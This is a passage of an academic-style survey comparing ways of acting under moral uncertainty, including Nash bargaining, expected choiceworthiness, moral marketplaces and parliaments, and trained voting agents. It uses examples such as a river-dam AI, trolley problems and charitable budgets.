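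Bargaining therefore protects an improbable model only as far as the fallback does. A designer who uses doing nothing as the fallback has decided that every model should be guaranteed at least the status quo, however unlikely it is to be right. Choosing the lottery instead assumes that a model should have influence in proportion to its credence. Either view may be reasonable, but neither follows from bargaining theory.

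### Four tests against averaging

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash solution with versions of expected choiceworthiness that rescale the theories' scores to have the same spread. They look at irrelevant options, risk, sensitivity to stakes, and how an agent divides up its decisions.

Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, illustrates the problem of irrelevant options. He is split between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans:

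| Grant | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, so including them on the list shouldn't change which option is chosen. But if the disagreement point is each theory's lowest available score and the credences are equal, the Nash solution is the disease programme when the rat proposal is left out and cash transfers when it is included. Rescaling the theories by their spread has a similar fault. Both methods can avoid it by ignoring any option that another beats under every theory, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two methods roughly tied on this test.

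Their next case concerns Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters much more than the killing under total utilitarianism, and much less under common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin each time. If she bargains over them together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and funds the work to reduce extinction risk.

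The combined deal is better, but an agent can't bargain over its whole future at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary. They call this the problem of small worlds. Expected choiceworthiness avoids it as long as the theories treat the issues as separable. If the river AI's value models bargained over a hundred rivers together, it might protect the few with rare fish and dam the rest, a trade they couldn't make by bargaining over one river at a time.

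Maximising the Nash product amounts to maximising the average logarithm of the gains, which makes the AI cautious about which theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an agent with equal credence in two theories, facing two equally likely states of the world. One act scores 2 and 1 under the theories in the first state, and 1 and 2 in the second. Another act always scores 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second. Both acts average 1.5, but if zero is the disagreement point, the Nash solution prefers the first act because its expected score is 1.5 under each theory.

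The Nash solution is cautious only about averages, so it can favour an act that, according to every theory, will end either extremely well or extremely badly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. If, under each theory, every dollar does as much good as the last, the Nash solution ranks splitting the money 60 to 40 equally with tossing a weighted coin to decide where all of it goes. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

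The last test is whether a theory's stakes have the right amount of influence. The Nash solution ignores each theory's units, so a theory can't dominate just by using huge numbers. Stakes can still count within a theory, as they did for Jenny. But the Nash solution is not immune to fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence puts two options 1,005 and 1,000 points above the disagreement point, while a theory with 1 per cent credence puts them 1 and 5 points above it. The Nash solution selects the second option, which the improbable theory favours, because the probable theory loses only a tiny fraction of its gain. That seems fair enough in this case, but the veto on the river is harder to accept.

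In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the problem of small worlds and the treatment of risk. But Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the published version as finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Giving each theory a share of the budget

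Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining by changing the disagreement point. In their "moral marketplace", each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends its own share as it likes.

The marketplace works well for a budget. Suppose the river AI has $100 million to divide between power supply, compensation for farmers and fish conservation, and each value model scores only its own programme, at one point per million dollars. Maximising expected choiceworthiness puts all the money into power. Maximin divides it into equal thirds, so Nature gets as much as Welfare. The marketplace gives $60 million to power, $38 million to farmers and $2 million to fish, because no representative would gain by trading. Nature's low credence limits its influence without removing it, which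 is what many people want from a compromise.

Trade matters when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane has equal credence in a theory on which it is good to create more happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. If each representative spent half of her savings, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Bed nets against malaria have some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend all the savings on them.

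An agent can't always divide its resources sensibly. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooded mine with 10 giraffes trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Partly blocking both washes debris into the shafts and kills everything. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

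| Option | Equal status | Unequal status | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the theories would lead to the outcome that both rank worst. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory's representative a lottery ticket. The winner decides what to do, and each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives accept it in place of the lottery. On these figures, maximin would select blocking A and expected choiceworthiness would select blocking B, so only bargaining selects the middle option of blocking neither.

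The tickets help much less in the river case. Welfare's 60 per cent chance of dictating the choice is so valuable to it that its representative would never agree to the small dam outright. The Nash solution with equal weights, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use, is a lottery with a 58 per cent chance of the large dam and 42 per cent of the small one. They also offer a version without randomising, in which the agent takes the most probable option, here the large dam. Nature then gets no more protection than under expected choiceworthiness. The lottery protects it somewhat better, but always ends in one dam or the other.

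The three authors disagree about the randomising version. In their example, an agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Under the lottery, the agent would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One author finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

Their answer to the problem of small worlds is that an agent's options are the plans it is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should bargain over both. She doesn't have to bargain over a plan for the rest of her life, because nobody can decide on one. An AI that can plan for a hundred rivers at once would have to bargain over all of them together, and its treatment of any one river could change if an upgrade allowed it to plan for a thousand.

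### Do cautious theories lose out?

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd finds that bargaining can penalise a theory for being risk-averse. He considers a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. If bargaining fails, a lottery with those odds decides which theory gets the whole budget. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse and scores a donation by the square root of its share of the budget. It then rates a certain 36 per cent as highly as a 60 per cent chance of everything, which weakens its bargaining position. The Nash solution gives health only about half the money.

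The egalitarian solution can give a cautious party somewhat more than the Nash solution does. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One agent's utility equals its share, and the cautious agent's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the cautious agent a third of the pie, and the egalitarian solution gives it about 38 per cent.

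Lloyd's objection doesn't apply when each theory owns part of a budget, because no theory faces a gamble, but it applies again with the lottery tickets. He also objects that the Nash solution can't handle theories that break the rules of expected utility, such as those that give extra weight to worst outcomes. Anyone drawn to maximin probably has some credence in such a theory. Lloyd therefore settles trades between theories by a different rule, which he calls Position Maximin.

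### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their version, the delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority, since the minority might win.

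A lottery might still select an option that nearly all the delegates detest. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Real politicians would notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so the method can assume they don't know.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She has 30 per cent in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a ban on pork. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because no theory counts strongly against it.

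They argue that averaging is bad at finding compromises like this. If two options score 10 and 1 under one theory and 1 and 10 under another, a third option that scores 5 under both can never have the highest average, whatever the credences and units. With equal credences and zero as the fallback, the Nash solution prefers the third option, because 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 1. But if lotteries are available, a coin toss between the first two options averages 5.5 under each theory, so the Nash solution and maximin both prefer it to the third option. This argument therefore works only for an agent that refuses to randomise.

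The river parliament would have 60 delegates for Welfare, 38 for Consent and 2 for Nature. Welfare's delegates expect an average of 83 if everyone votes for their favourite option, so they have no reason to accept the small dam, which would give them 60. They vote for the large dam and win. Newberry and Ord designed the system to resist the tyranny of the majority, but it can do so only when the majority likes some compromise nearly as much as its first choice.

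Majority votes in a parliament can also produce cycles. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect. Bundling more decisions together reduces the harm, but a parliament that had to settle everything at once would give little practical guidance.

### Voting agents and runaway trolleys

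Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built an early working version of a similar idea. They trained a separate voter for each moral theory and gave it a budget of votes to spend for or against the actions of a single simulated agent. The agent took the action with the most votes, after each voter's votes were weighted by the credence in its theory. They called this Nash voting because training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing only its own votes. It doesn't use Nash's bargaining solution.

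In one small grid world, a trolley was heading for a group of X people. The body could do nothing, divert the trolley into two other people, or push a large man into its path:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert into two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the natural compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. The agent for the theory with the higher credence put all its votes on that theory's preferred action and won. In a simpler problem with two actions, the result was the same however many people were on the track. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agents faced two trolley problems in a row, because an agent could then save votes for the more important one.

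Ecoffet and Lehman also trained the agents without telling them which theory they would face. In that setup, the agents sometimes settled on diverting the trolley, which suggests that knowing their opponent had helped them vote tactically. This poses a difficulty for Newberry and Ord's parliament, which relies on the delegates not knowing how the decision will really be made. A designer can stipulate this ignorance for imaginary delegates, but trained agents may learn the real rule from experience.

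The alternative was variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to equal variance and counts them as votes. It chose to divert the trolley when the credences were close, and more often as X grew. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added an irrelevant option, a "doomsday" button that both theories rated as terrible, the AI often switched from diverting a trolley to doing nothing, although it never pressed the button. This happened because more of the utilitarian theory's influence went to votes against doomsday, which left less for the choice between diverting and doing nothing.

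These experiments did not test maximin or Nash bargaining, but the table shows what each would choose. Maximin would divert the trolley whenever X is more than 2, whatever the credences. Nash bargaining with doing nothing as the fallback would never divert it, even to save a million people, because doing nothing is already the best option under the deontological theory and no deal could improve on it by that theory's standards.

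### Later tests

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) built a planner that considers several moral theories over a sequence of actions, and tested it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The planner judges plans by how they would look in hindsight, so the study doesn't test bargaining. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets people enter their credences in different worldviews and see how to divide a charitable budget between projects, but they have to choose the procedure for dividing it.

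Engineers use Nash bargaining to train models on several objectives at once. At each step, every objective has a gradient, which is the change to the model that would improve that objective fastest. According to *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), the disagreement point in this kind of training is usually to leave the model unchanged. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models. It looks for weights such that each objective's weight times the overlap between its gradient and the combined update is about 1.

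When the equation holds exactly, the overlap is positive for every objective, so a small enough update improves them all. The do-nothing veto therefore applies at each of thousands of tiny steps. This makes sense when engineers want every objective to improve. But if the objectives were moral theories, a theory with very little credence could stop training as soon as no further step improved its score.

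Moore and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people like such compromises. They asked people which of three health proposals was the best compromise for three groups of equal size. For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger total saving, but the second has the larger product of the three groups' savings. When different proposals had the largest total and the largest product, people strongly preferred the one with the largest product. The language models they tested had noticeably different preferences.

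This is evidence against simple addition, but weaker evidence for Nash over maximin. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and leximin ranks all combinations of those numbers in the same order as the Nash product. In a second set, benefits were drawn at random from 1 to 101, so the two rules could rank options differently. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred a larger total to a better result for the worst-off. All of these studies were about how to share benefits between groups of people, so they are more relevant to an AI that has to settle a public dispute than to one that is trying to work out which value model is true.
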